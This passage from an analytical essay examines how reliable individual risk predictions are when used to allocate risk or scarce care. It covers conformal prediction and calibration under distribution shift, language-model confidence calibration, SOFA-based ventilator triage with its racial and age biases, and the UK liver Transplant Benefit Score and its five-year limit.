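If the true risk is 20%, the range must be at least 87.5 percentage points wide on average. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the minimum average width is 1 in 1,000, ten times the Cruise threshold. Neither minimum shrinks with more data, because the data can't rule out that each person's outcome was certain in advance. This limit doesn't apply to the rule of three, which bounds only an average over collisions.

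Researchers who publish narrow ranges for individuals therefore have to rely on assumptions. Monfort and Mueller, for instance, assumed that a pedestrian's log-odds of injury rise linearly with age. That may well be reasonable, but the accuracy of the range depends on it.

Prediction sets can also have good coverage on average but fail for the people to whom an AI would shift risk. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) tested predictions of death in two collections of intensive-care records, using sets meant to include the true outcome 90% of the time. One version set separate cutoffs for patients who died and patients who survived so that both groups would have good coverage. But among the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk, the sets for those who died included "death" 0% of the time in one collection and 1.5% in the other.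 A hospital that moved resources away from these low-risk patients would have had almost no warning about which of them would die.

Setting separate cutoffs for each combination of risk level and outcome raised those figures to 92% and 89%. But the smallest combination had only 16 patients in one collection and 11 in the other. In groups that small, the 90% rule sets the cutoff at the largest value, so it depends on a single patient. A cutoff that catches deaths among low-risk patients will probably also put "death" in the sets of many low-risk patients who survive, which makes the warning less useful.

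### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once, is a partial answer to the problem of averages. The procedure in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* starts with any model and searches for a group in which the people with a given score have the event noticeably more or less often than the score implies. It corrects their scores and repeats the search until it finds no such group. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, so the process has to end, and the final model is at least as accurate as the original. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that doesn't need a list of groups to protect in advance and is part of hundreds of models in use at Meta.

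But a computer must still be able to identify the groups from the recorded data, and the groups must be large enough to measure. The Cruise car might have met the first condition, since its software could have picked out "collisions just after a pedestrian disappeared from tracking nearby" as a group. Cruise probably had too few examples to meet the second, since its staff called tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", according to documents that Koopman cites.

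Having many groups also requires a lot of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that if the number of groups can grow as the permitted error shrinks, the number of cases needed rises with roughly the inverse cube of that error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases. For ordinary calibration, or for a small, fixed list of groups such as a few age bands, the number rises with the inverse square, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

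The usual measure of error can also hide large errors in small groups, because it weights each group's error by the group's size. Suppose one collision in 1,000 is of a dangerous type, and the model underestimates the risk in those collisions by 50 percentage points. This adds only 0.05 percentage points to the measured error. A model can therefore pass a strict test of multicalibration and still be badly wrong about a tiny group, even one that the test explicitly checks. Developers can weight small groups more heavily, but then they need enough cases from each.

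### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that some differences hardly affect the estimates while others ruin them, and it isn't always obvious beforehand which ones will.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) forecast the positions of vehicles in *nuScenes*, a public collection of driving recordings, by assuming that each vehicle would keep the same speed and direction. Conformal margins set in Boston would have worked almost as well in Singapore, where the streets are different and people drive on the left, because the margin for 90% coverage was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. But margins set on vehicles driving straight covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles. A better forecasting model would probably anticipate some turns,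 but the result is still a problem for planners that choose between road users, since people often turn or swerve in an emergency.

The test also shows that a coverage guarantee may be of little practical use. A circle with a radius of 24 metres can contain the vehicle 90% of the time and still give a planner almost no help in deciding where to steer, because it covers several lanes of traffic and everyone in them.

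Corrupted sensor data cause a similar problem. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested software that locates objects in three dimensions from a car's sensors. Standard recalibration improved the software's probabilities on ordinary data but barely improved them on corrupted data. Methods that also accounted for how unusual the input was did better. The Cruise car's lidar was working properly but could detect only a leg, so a check for unusual input might have been more useful there than a better-calibrated probability of a side impact.

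Uncertainty estimates can also become unreliable when a model is used at a new hospital. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) used gene activity to predict which patients with sepsis would die, and tested each model on a group of patients outside its training data. One model averaged 91% coverage against a target of 90%. Others fell well short, even though they ranked patients about as well. Recalibrating on patients from the new group brought coverage back close to 90%, so the shortfall came mainly from the change of hospital. To recalibrate, a hospital must first record outcomes for its own patients. This is much harder to do for crashes, because each new outcome may be a serious injury.

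*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports the most severe failure. Its five models for kidney disease had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on data like those used to train them. On a very different group of hospital patients, they ranked people no better than chance, and the coverage of their conformal sets fell to between 21% and 25%. This drop could not have been predicted from the perfect scores on the original data. The study presents this as a stress test, so the figures shouldn't be read as estimates of how the models would do in an ordinary clinic.

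### Probabilities from language models

A language model can state a probability for almost anything, including injuries for which nobody has fitted a risk curve. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating chance-level confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

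Stated probabilities can be far too high on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry and asked how likely it was to resolve each one. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.092 it would have scored by giving every conjecture the overall rate of 10.3%. That rate isn't a fixed property of the model, since it partly reflects how much effort went into each attempt. The estimates were better at ranking the conjectures by difficulty, with an AUC of 0.714. They could help to decide which conjecture to try first, but a rule that compared them with a fixed threshold would make serious errors.

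Language models also forecast public events, and the forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters. Even if the bots did as well as the professionals, predicting one person's injury would be a different task. A forecaster may have weeks to collect information about an election or a court case, much of it public, while a car has a fraction of a second and its sensors cannot measure the thickness of somebody's ribs. Forecasting scores are also a poor test of estimates of very small risks. Among 1,000 events, we would expect one to happen if each had a chance of 1 in 1,000, and probably none if each had a chance of 1 in 10,000, so we could not reliably tell the two apart even with a large tournament.

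Public questions also have answers that everyone can check later. A decision to shift risk depends on what would happen under two courses of action, but only one of them is taken. The Cruise car pulled over, so nobody can know whether another vehicle would have hit it if it had stayed where it was.

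## Ventilator triage by the SOFA score

Ventilator triage is easier to check afterwards than a car's choice in a crash. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 30 American states wrote plans for rationing ventilators in case hospitals ran out. Hospitals very rarely had to use the plans, so most patients whom a plan would have refused got a ventilator anyway, and researchers could look up whether they lived. According to *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines in a Cohort* (Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021), nearly 90% of the states with triage rules relied on some version of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA.

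### Six organ systems and a cut-off

To calculate a SOFA score, doctors give each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points and add them up, so totals run from 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients. They judge the lungs by the oxygen in the blood, the circulation by blood pressure, the liver by bilirubin, clotting by the platelet count, the brain by a coma scale, and the kidneys by creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood.

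The plans grouped these totals into priority bands. In New York, patients with 7 points or fewer came first, those with 8 to 11 came second, and those with 12 or more came last, with a lottery to break ties. Pennsylvania's top band stopped at 5 points and Maryland's at 8, and both plans also counted long-term illnesses. In a severe shortage, only patients in the top band would get ventilators.

New York's plan also allowed doctors to take a ventilator away. After a trial period on the ventilator, doctors would recalculate each patient's score, and a patient who was too ill or not improving could lose the ventilator to someone else. This clearly shifts risk from one person to another, since the first patient would keep the ventilator by default.

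Intensive-care specialists designed SOFA in the 1990s to describe and monitor organ failure. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* (2026) contrasts it with scores designed mainly to predict deaths. SOFA does help predict survival, at least for large groups. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021), Miller, Han and colleagues applied New York's bands to 111,885 intensive-care stays from 2014 and 2015. About 5% of patients in the top band died in hospital, compared with 21% in the second and 50% in the last.

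Very few patients seem to have lost a ventilator under these plans. In 2021 the critical-care physician Deepshikha Ashana wrote in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores* that no hospital had yet had to use its plan. But *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports one case of rationing in the city in spring 2020. Idaho activated its plan, which ranked patients by SOFA, in September 2021, according to BMJ's *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) and revised ventilator triage guidance* (2021). Activation allows hospitals to ration but doesn't show that any did.

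### How well the score picks survivors

Ashana and colleagues tested SOFA on 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA's AUC for predicting death in hospital was 0.68, compared with 0.76 for LAPS2, a score based on laboratory tests.

SOFA did worse among patients whose lungs had already failed. Jezmir and colleagues studied 2,272 adults with COVID-19 on ventilators at hospitals across the United States. The AUC for predicting death within 28 days was 0.61 for New York's SOFA bands and 0.64 for the exact SOFA score. Colorado's rule, which adds points for long-term illnesses, reached 0.67.

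The team also simulated a doctor's choice by drawing pairs of patients, one who had lived and one who had died. New York's rule put both patients in the same band in about half the pairs and left the choice to a lottery. In the other pairs, it picked the survivor 72% of the time. Counting the lotteries, it picked the survivor in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for coin tosses alone. With groups of five patients, 94% of the choices went to a lottery.

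Different triage rules can also rank different patients last. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (2020) applied two sets of rules to the same intensive-care patients. One placed 4.3% of them in its lowest-priority group and the other placed 8.9%, and the two groups were made up of largely different patients.

Much of SOFA's error comes from leaving out age. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,660 patients on life support in the Midwest, fitting models to data from in and around Chicago and testing them on data from near St. Louis. In the test, the AUC was 0.54 for SOFA alone, barely better than chance, and 0.62 with age added. SOFA implied nearly the same risk of death for patients under 40 (13%) as for those over 80 (14%), but 5% of the younger group died, compared with 31% of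 the older group.

Many states have nevertheless removed age from their triage plans, following guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents with automated cars also exclude age.

### Overestimated deaths among Black patients

Ashana's team found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. LAPS2 did the same, though it was better calibrated overall. Using the observed death rates, the researchers estimated that SOFA had wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top band, or about four in five of the Black patients it had placed in lower bands.

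Miller and colleagues found a similar bias in their records from 118 hospitals. They had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by 2 SOFA points before Black and white patients who qualified for a ventilator had the same odds of death, after adjusting for differences between hospitals. The change would have moved between 2.3% and 15.6% of Black patients' stays to a higher priority, depending on the plan and the severity of the shortage. Even the 2.3% was more than half of the Black patients whom Pennsylvania's plan would have turned away in a mild shortage.

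The 15.6% figure probably overstates how many Black patients would lose out to white patients at higher risk. The three plans split the SOFA score into bands at different points, so subtracting one plan's counts from another's gives death rates for narrower ranges.

| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–7 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
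| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12–14 | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| 15 or more | 68.6% | 60.6% |

The 15.6% are all the Black patients with 6 or 7 points, just below Pennsylvania's top band. Their death rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of white patients with the same scores. Near these scores, each extra SOFA point adds 3 or 4 percentage points to white patients' risk, so the gap equals about half a SOFA point. Miller and colleagues needed 2 points because they were equalising the average for everyone admitted, including a great many patients with very low scores, among whom Black patients did relatively best. Adjusting for hospital would probably widen the gap at 6 and 7 points, as it did in the top band, but the gap would have to grow a good deal to justify a 2-point shift.

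There is still good evidence of some bias. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026) cites a study of 166,751 intensive-care patients in which SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

Creatinine accounts for part of the miscalibration. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well, so they can get extra SOFA points without being sicker. In Miller and colleagues' data, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney points. Ashana's team recalculated SOFA without creatinine, which reduced the miscalibration but did not remove it. Colorado changed its version of the score in 2021 for the same reason. The blood-clotting points had the opposite error. Black patients had 9% higher odds of death than white patients with the same clotting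 points, so correcting the kidney points alone cannot make the whole score accurate.

Black patients can also rank lower when the score is roughly accurate. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) examines 498 patients whom six Boston-area hospitals had scored in case ventilators ran short. The Massachusetts score, which combined SOFA with long-term illness or life expectancy, showed no significant miscalibration for Black or white patients, though the sample was small. It put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest-priority group, compared with 8.1% of everyone else. Riviello and colleagues attribute this to Black patients arriving sicker, which a more accurate score would not change.

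### Two patients near a cut-off

In the Chicago-area hospitals studied by Hermsen and colleagues, SOFA scores implied that 23.6% of Black patients would die, and 20.5% did. For white patients, the implied rate was 22.9% and the actual rate was 25.9%. The scores therefore overestimated mortality by about 3 percentage points for Black patients and underestimated it by about 3 for white patients.

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator left, and its cut-off for the top band corresponds to a 23% risk of death. A Black patient has a predicted risk of 24% and a white patient has 22%, so the white patient gets the ventilator. If each prediction is off by its group's average error, the true risks are 21% and 25%, and the Black patient should have had it. If the predictions were instead 40% and 15%, the corrected risks would be 37% and 18%, and the white patient would still come first.

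The order reverses only if the Black patient's predicted risk is less than 6 points higher than the white patient's, 6 points being the sum of the two errors. If both patients are Black or both are white, the group error cancels out and the order stays the same.

Each reversal in this example lowers expected survival by 4 percentage points, or one life lost in every 25 such choices. The total loss of life is small, but all of these mistakes harm Black patients.

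SOFA's errors by age were much larger. In the St. Louis hospitals, it overestimated the risk of death by 8 percentage points for patients under 40 and underestimated it by 17 points for those over 80. With errors of that size, it could give an 85-year-old priority over a 30-year-old whose predicted risk was up to 25 points higher, even though the 30-year-old was more likely to live.

### Lotteries, queues and bedside judgement

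A hospital without enough ventilators has to choose who gets one, so defenders of SOFA can reasonably ask what would replace it. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for two alternatives, both of which ignore who is likely to survive. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance. First come, first served is simple and is what hospitals ordinarily do, but it penalises people who can't get to hospital early because they lack transport or good information.

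Doctors could also decide case by case. They may notice things that a score leaves out, but they may be biased or inconsistent, and the task would fall to already overstretched staff. A score at least lets outsiders check how a hospital made its decisions.

In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) compared several triage rules using 3,707 ventilated admissions in Rochester, New York. Their simulation paired patients at random and gave each pair one ventilator. With a lottery, 363 of every 1,000 patients survived. The table shows how many more each rule saved than the lottery.

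| Rule | Extra lives saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 |
| Colorado (SOFA bands, other illnesses and age) | 26.3 |
| Exact SOFA score | 16.7 |
| New York (SOFA bands) | 13.1 |
| Maryland (SOFA bands and severe illness) | 8.5 |

SOFA would have saved slightly more lives than the lottery. Both patients would have died even with a ventilator in only about 8% of the pairs, so perfect foresight would have saved roughly 100 more lives per 1,000 than the lottery. New York's rule achieved about an eighth of that gain, largely because 86% of the patients scored 7 or less and so shared the top priority band.

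The results by race also differed from those in the earlier studies. Black and Hispanic patients in Rochester were younger than white patients and had slightly lower SOFA scores on average, so most of the rules favoured them. Ranking by age saved the most lives overall, but among white patients it saved only 4.4 more per 1,000 than a lottery, compared with 13.5 more under New York's rule.

In the Boston data, the Massachusetts score's advantage over a lottery depended on the size of the shortage. When Riviello and colleagues supposed that 30 of 244 ventilated patients had to go without a ventilator, the score led to 8 extra deaths and a lottery to 23. When 140 had to go without, the score led to 76 and the lottery to 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The score was good at identifying a small number of patients who would probably die anyway, but much less useful for choosing among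 the rest. The lottery didn't consistently reduce deaths in any racial group.

These simulations assume that everyone refused a ventilator dies. If so, a ventilator's benefit to a patient is the patient's chance of surviving with it, and ranking patients by predicted survival also ranks them by benefit. Riviello and colleagues think the assumption was nearly true in Boston, where doctors were using ventilators only after other treatments had failed. Elsewhere, some of the healthier patients might survive without one. Ranking by SOFA would then give ventilators to people who needed them less, and the simulations would overstate the number of lives it saved.

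The evidence on queues and bedside judgement is thinner. If order of arrival is unrelated to prognosis, a queue should save about as many lives as a lottery. The 2026 study by Walsh and colleagues compares eight strategies, including a queue and a lottery but not a doctor's unaided judgement. So far they have published only the method.

### Taking a ventilator from a patient

The studies described so far mostly concern who gets a ventilator first. In their 2023 study, Walsh and colleagues also simulated New York's rule for taking ventilators away. They used the records of 674 patients at a New York City hospital system in spring 2020 and assumed that rationing would begin once 250 ventilators were in use. Over the 15 days of the simulated crisis, about 164 patients were refused a ventilator or had one withdrawn. Withdrawals made up 94% of these cases.

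The rule tended to move ventilators to patients who were less likely to survive. Of the patients who lost or were refused a ventilator under the rule, 44.4% had in reality survived, compared with 34.8% of the new patients who received one taken from someone else. On these figures, letting patients keep their ventilators might well have saved more lives, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). About half of the daily scores also lacked a result for at least one organ, and the researchers counted missing results as normal.

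The fault lay partly in how the rule used the score: it put patients who were slow to improve in the same lowest-priority band as those close to death, and chose among them at random. Nearly half of the patients who lost or were refused a ventilator had been on one for a week or more, with a middling score or a low one that had stopped falling. About 61% of that group had survived.

Walsh and colleagues then divided the lowest band by the current score, so that the sickest would lose their ventilators first. Only 25.3% of the patients this version selected had survived. The improvement did not require a more accurate score, since the new version used the same six organ measurements. But the researchers designed and tested it on the same patients, so it may do less well elsewhere. It also selected more people, about 188, because very ill patients no longer kept their ventilators until they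 died.

### SOFA-2 and the current plans

Specialists published a revised score, SOFA-2, in 2025. It keeps the six organ systems and the 0 to 4 points for each, but accounts for newer drugs and devices and changes some cut-offs to match the risk of death more closely. Doctors can also score the lungs from a measure of oxygen saturation. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (2025) reports that the developers validated SOFA-2 on more than a million patients in several countries.

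SOFA-2 ranks patients only slightly better than the original score. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the old score in the original tests, and notes that the effect of the change on individual patients was still unclear. Those figures come from intensive-care patients in general. The old score also did much better in that group than it had among ventilated patients with COVID-19. A higher AUC would not show that the bias by race or age had gone, because AUC doesn't measure calibration.

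The plans have been slow to change. In 2025, Hermsen and colleagues still described the original SOFA as the cornerstone of most plans. BMJ warned in 2021 that there was no effective process for updating influential model plans once states had copied them. A state that wanted to adopt SOFA-2 would also have to reconsider its score bands, because some patients have a different total under the new score, so a cut-off at 7 points would no longer admit the same people.

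## The UK liver transplant score

Most of the ventilator studies assumed that a patient who was refused a ventilator would die. The United Kingdom's Transplant Benefit Score instead estimates how long a patient would live without a transplant. For each donated liver, it also estimates how long every eligible patient would live with that liver, and ranks them by the difference. The score has been used since March 2018 to choose the recipients of about six livers a week, so there are years of results to examine.

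### How a liver reaches a patient

Before 2018, a liver normally went to the transplant hospital for the donor's area, and doctors there picked the recipient, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). In 2013 the transplant service set up a working group to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The group recommended ranking patients by benefit.

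NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current rules. A liver from a brain-dead adult goes first to patients who will die very soon without one, then to several small groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer. If none of them takes it, a computer chooses at random between two lists. It has a 90% chance of choosing the list of people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and the score ranks the people on that list. The other list ranks people who need a transplant for less common reasons by waiting time. If the surgeon declines an offer, the liver goes to the next patient.

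The score decides only some cases, because livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to hospitals, which choose the patient themselves. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. In 2,389 of them, just over a third, the liver went to a patient the score had ranked.

### Two survival models and a five-year limit

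The score combines two statistical models, which Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the transplant service's own account. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other predicts survival after a transplant. Both are Cox regressions, a standard method that adjusts a reference survival curve $S_0(t)$ to fit a particular patient:

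$$S(t)=S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\cdots)}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of being alive at time $t$, each $x$ is a fact about the patient or donor, and each $\beta$ is its weight. If the exponent is 2, a 90% chance of surviving the first year becomes 81%.

The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of liver disease, kidney function, blood tests such as bilirubin and sodium, and, for cancer patients, the size and number of the tumours. It also uses six facts about the donor, such as age, diabetes and cause of death, because the same patient can expect to live longer with one liver than with another.

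The score is the area between the two survival curves over the next five years:

$$\text{score}=\int_0^{5\text{ years}}\bigl[S_{\text{transplant}}(t)-S_{\text{list}}(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

The score is the number of extra days that the patient can expect to live within five years. Days after that don't count. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, write that the limit exists because the developers had only five years of follow-up data readily available.

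Suppose a 30-year-old would live 4 years without a liver transplant and 35 years with one. A 65-year-old would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one. The transplant would add 31 years to the younger patient's life and 11 to the older patient's. The table shows how much of each gain counts under different time limits.

| Time limit | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old |
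|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| 10 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| 20 years | 16 years | 11 years |
| None | 31 years | 11 years |

The five-year limit leaves out 30 of the younger patient's 31 years, so the older patient comes first. A ten-year limit would not change the order. The younger patient would come first only if the limit were longer than 15 years, and predictions that far ahead would have to rely on data from transplant patients who received much older forms of care.

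Even so, the 65-year-old may be the right choice. The 30-year-old can wait up to four years for another liver, and the 65-year-old cannot. If a second liver arrives in time, both patients live, so the younger one loses much less than 31 years by being passed over. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but a patient who is passed over may still get a later liver. This argument is weaker if the younger patient keeps losing to new arrivals, which can easily happen when the score rises only as the patient gets sicker.

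### Errors in a difference

Subtracting one prediction from another can turn two small percentage errors into a large one. Suppose each prediction has a standard error of 5%. A patient who would live 1,600 of the next 1,826 days with a transplant and 1,300 without one has a benefit of 300 days. The standard errors of the two predictions are 80 and 65 days, and if the errors are independent, the benefit has a standard error of $\sqrt{80^2+65^2}=103$ days, or 34%. If the patient would instead live only 260 days without a transplant, the benefit is 1,340 days and its standard error is 81 days, or 6%.

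The order of those two patients is safe because the gap between them is wide. Patients with similar benefits are harder to rank. If a third patient would live 1,600 days with a transplant and 1,200 without, the benefit is 400 days, 100 more than the first patient's. If the four survival predictions have independent errors and the prior is flat, there is a 24% chance that the first patient would benefit more. But both patients would receive the same liver, so errors about the liver largely cancel. If the two predictions of survival with a transplant shared all their error, the chance of a wrong order would fall to 13%.

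Survival without a transplant is the harder of the two to predict, because the patients who most need a transplant tend to get one, and nobody observes how long they would have lived without it. Suppose 100 people join a list. Half are very ill and have a 60% risk of dying within a year without a transplant, and the other half are stable and have a 10% risk. If nobody received a transplant, 35 would die. If surgeons immediately transplant 40 of the 50 very ill patients, about 11 of the remaining 60 die, so the risk without a transplant appears to be 18% instead of 35%.

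Statisticians can correct for this by giving extra weight to the very ill patients who were not transplanted. In the example, each of those ten would count as five people, which brings the estimate back to 35%. The correction works only if the records show who was very ill. When doctors act on something that nobody wrote down, such as how frail a patient looks, the model will still underestimate the danger of waiting. The correction also fails if every very ill patient gets a transplant, because no untransplanted ones are left to give extra weight to.

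*Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* points out that predictions of survival with and without a transplant should both start on the day of the operation, because a transplant can't add to survival before then. Earlier studies of benefit used data from the day patients joined the waiting list, when they may have been much healthier. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* uses each patient's latest blood tests to recalculate their prospects at a series of dates. Its forecasts stop at three years, even shorter than the British limit.

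### Cancer that seemed to prolong life

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues (2023) tested the score on simulated patients with chronic liver disease. They added liver cancer to each patient's record and changed nothing else. The predicted survival without a transplant rose by a median factor of 2.08 for a small cancer, 2.07 for several cancers and 1.49 for a large one. Adding cancer therefore made a patient less likely to be offered a liver.

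In practice, patients with cancer were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated (interval 1.22 to 2.06). The allocation rules may explain part of that excess, since patients who get few offers wait longer and have more time to deteriorate. But the excess is hard to reconcile with a model in which cancer doubles survival.

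The mistake probably came from using separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different sources of data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or otherwise healthier. If so, each model could be reasonable for its own patients, but comparisons between the two models' estimates would be wrong, as they can be when a planner compares a pedestrian's injury curve with a driver's. In the system's first three years, excluding the months when COVID-19 suspended it, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score.

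Transplant doctors in Leeds and London defended the score in a letter to *The Lancet*, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment under the article by Narayanan and colleagues, the doctors argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and that these patients do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back.

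The first half of that argument could explain why cancer patients as a group might survive longer on the list, but it cannot explain the result of the simulation, which added cancer and left the blood tests unchanged. The second half is stronger. If cancer often returns after an early transplant, the benefit is smaller and a low rank may be right. But that is a reason to predict shorter survival after the transplant. Attia and colleagues found the fault in the prediction of survival without one, so even if some patients' low ranks were right, they were based on a faulty prediction.

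### Older patients move up

Age has a larger effect on who gets a liver. In 2024 the same team calculated scores using synthetic data and the records of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the list. The table gives the median predictions.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
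|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group's median score was nearly twice the younger group's, although the two groups were equally ill by the usual measures. On UKELD, the British scale of liver disease severity, both had a median of 56. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the minimum normally required to join the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems favoured neither age group.

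Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days, while predicted survival with a transplant differs by 26 days. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the five-year limit puts nearly everyone's predicted survival after a transplant close to four and a half years, so the score mostly measures how soon someone will die without one. They find this ironic because the transplant service had presented the prediction of survival after a transplant as the main advantage over the old system.

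A patient group had warned about the limit in 2015, three years before the score came into use. The limit became more widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on a 31-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis who had learned by accident that a score would decide her priority for a transplant. Her doctors could not override it, and she could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest this is slightly overstated, since younger patients could get an offer if they became extremely ill.

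After the score was introduced, a larger share of livers went to older patients. Death rates on the waiting list evened out across age groups, and short-term deaths fell. The monitoring report shows that the ages of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly (p = 0.00066). The median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, so an older waiting list does not explain the change.

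### A wrong estimate or a disputed aim

Better data would have corrected the cancer error, because accurate survival predictions would not have given patients extra years for having a tumour. But even perfect predictions would not change the five-year limit. The 30-year-old in the invented example would still get credit for one year and the 65-year-old for four, and both figures would be correct. Recalibrating the models therefore cannot help younger patients whose extra years fall outside the limit.

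Whether the limit is a flaw depends on what the system is for. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims, to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. A short limit suits the second aim because it favours people who will die soon, but it serves the first poorly because it ignores most of the years that a young patient gains. The developers seem to have settled this conflict through the data they had, without anyone openly deciding that years beyond the fifth should not count.

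Narayanan and colleagues object to this kind of hidden choice. They accept that hospitals need some rule, that livers are scarce and that the new system saved more lives than the old one. But they say public discussion concentrated on the facts fed into the score, such as age, when the choice of what to predict had more effect on who came first. They also think that systems like this one are utilitarian, meaning they are designed to produce the greatest total benefit, without a democratic decision that they should be. Many people would give some priority to patients born with liver disease over those who developed it through drinking, and better predictions couldn't settle whether to do so.

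The size of the age effect is harder to classify. The models predict that, without a transplant, a typical younger patient will live more than three times as long as an older patient with the same UKELD. Older people may well die sooner from equally severe liver disease, and Narayanan and colleagues treat this part of the prediction as correct. But the Edinburgh researchers warned that the follow-up was limited and that the waiting-list data might be biased, for example if surgeons had transplanted the sickest patients of one age group sooner than those of another.

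The more even death rates offer some support for the prediction. If the models had greatly exaggerated the danger to older patients, the score would have moved too many livers to them, and younger patients would probably have ended up with the higher death rate. This is weak evidence, because doctors could still direct livers from the other type of donor to younger patients whom the score had passed over. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) nevertheless asked the transplant service to address the age concerns. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that usually begins before middle age.

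### Deaths before and after the change

The transplant service's main defence is that fewer people die waiting. Allen and colleagues reported that deaths on the list fell significantly in the first two years (p < 0.0001), and that patients survived longer from the day they joined it (p = 0.005). Before the launch, they had simulated three ways of allocating livers to a separate set of patients: by need alone, by survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two. Allocating by the difference gave the best result on deaths and years of life combined.

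The monitoring report covers adults who joined the list up to 2025. The table pools the report's yearly counts. The first three columns of figures show the share who died, or left the list because their condition worsened, within each period.

| Joined the list | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years | Transplanted within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | 5.6% | 10.9% | 12.9% | 67% |
| March 2018 – March 2020 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 9.0% | 72% |
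| March 2020 – March 2021 | 4.7% | 11.5% | 13.7% | 61% |
| Since March 2021 | 3.6% | 8.7% | 11.8% | 60% |

Much of the large early improvement has gone. Since March 2021, losses within three months have stayed about a third below their old level, but losses within two years are only about one percentage point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The pandemic explains the bad year in the middle, but the later figures have not returned to those of the first two years.

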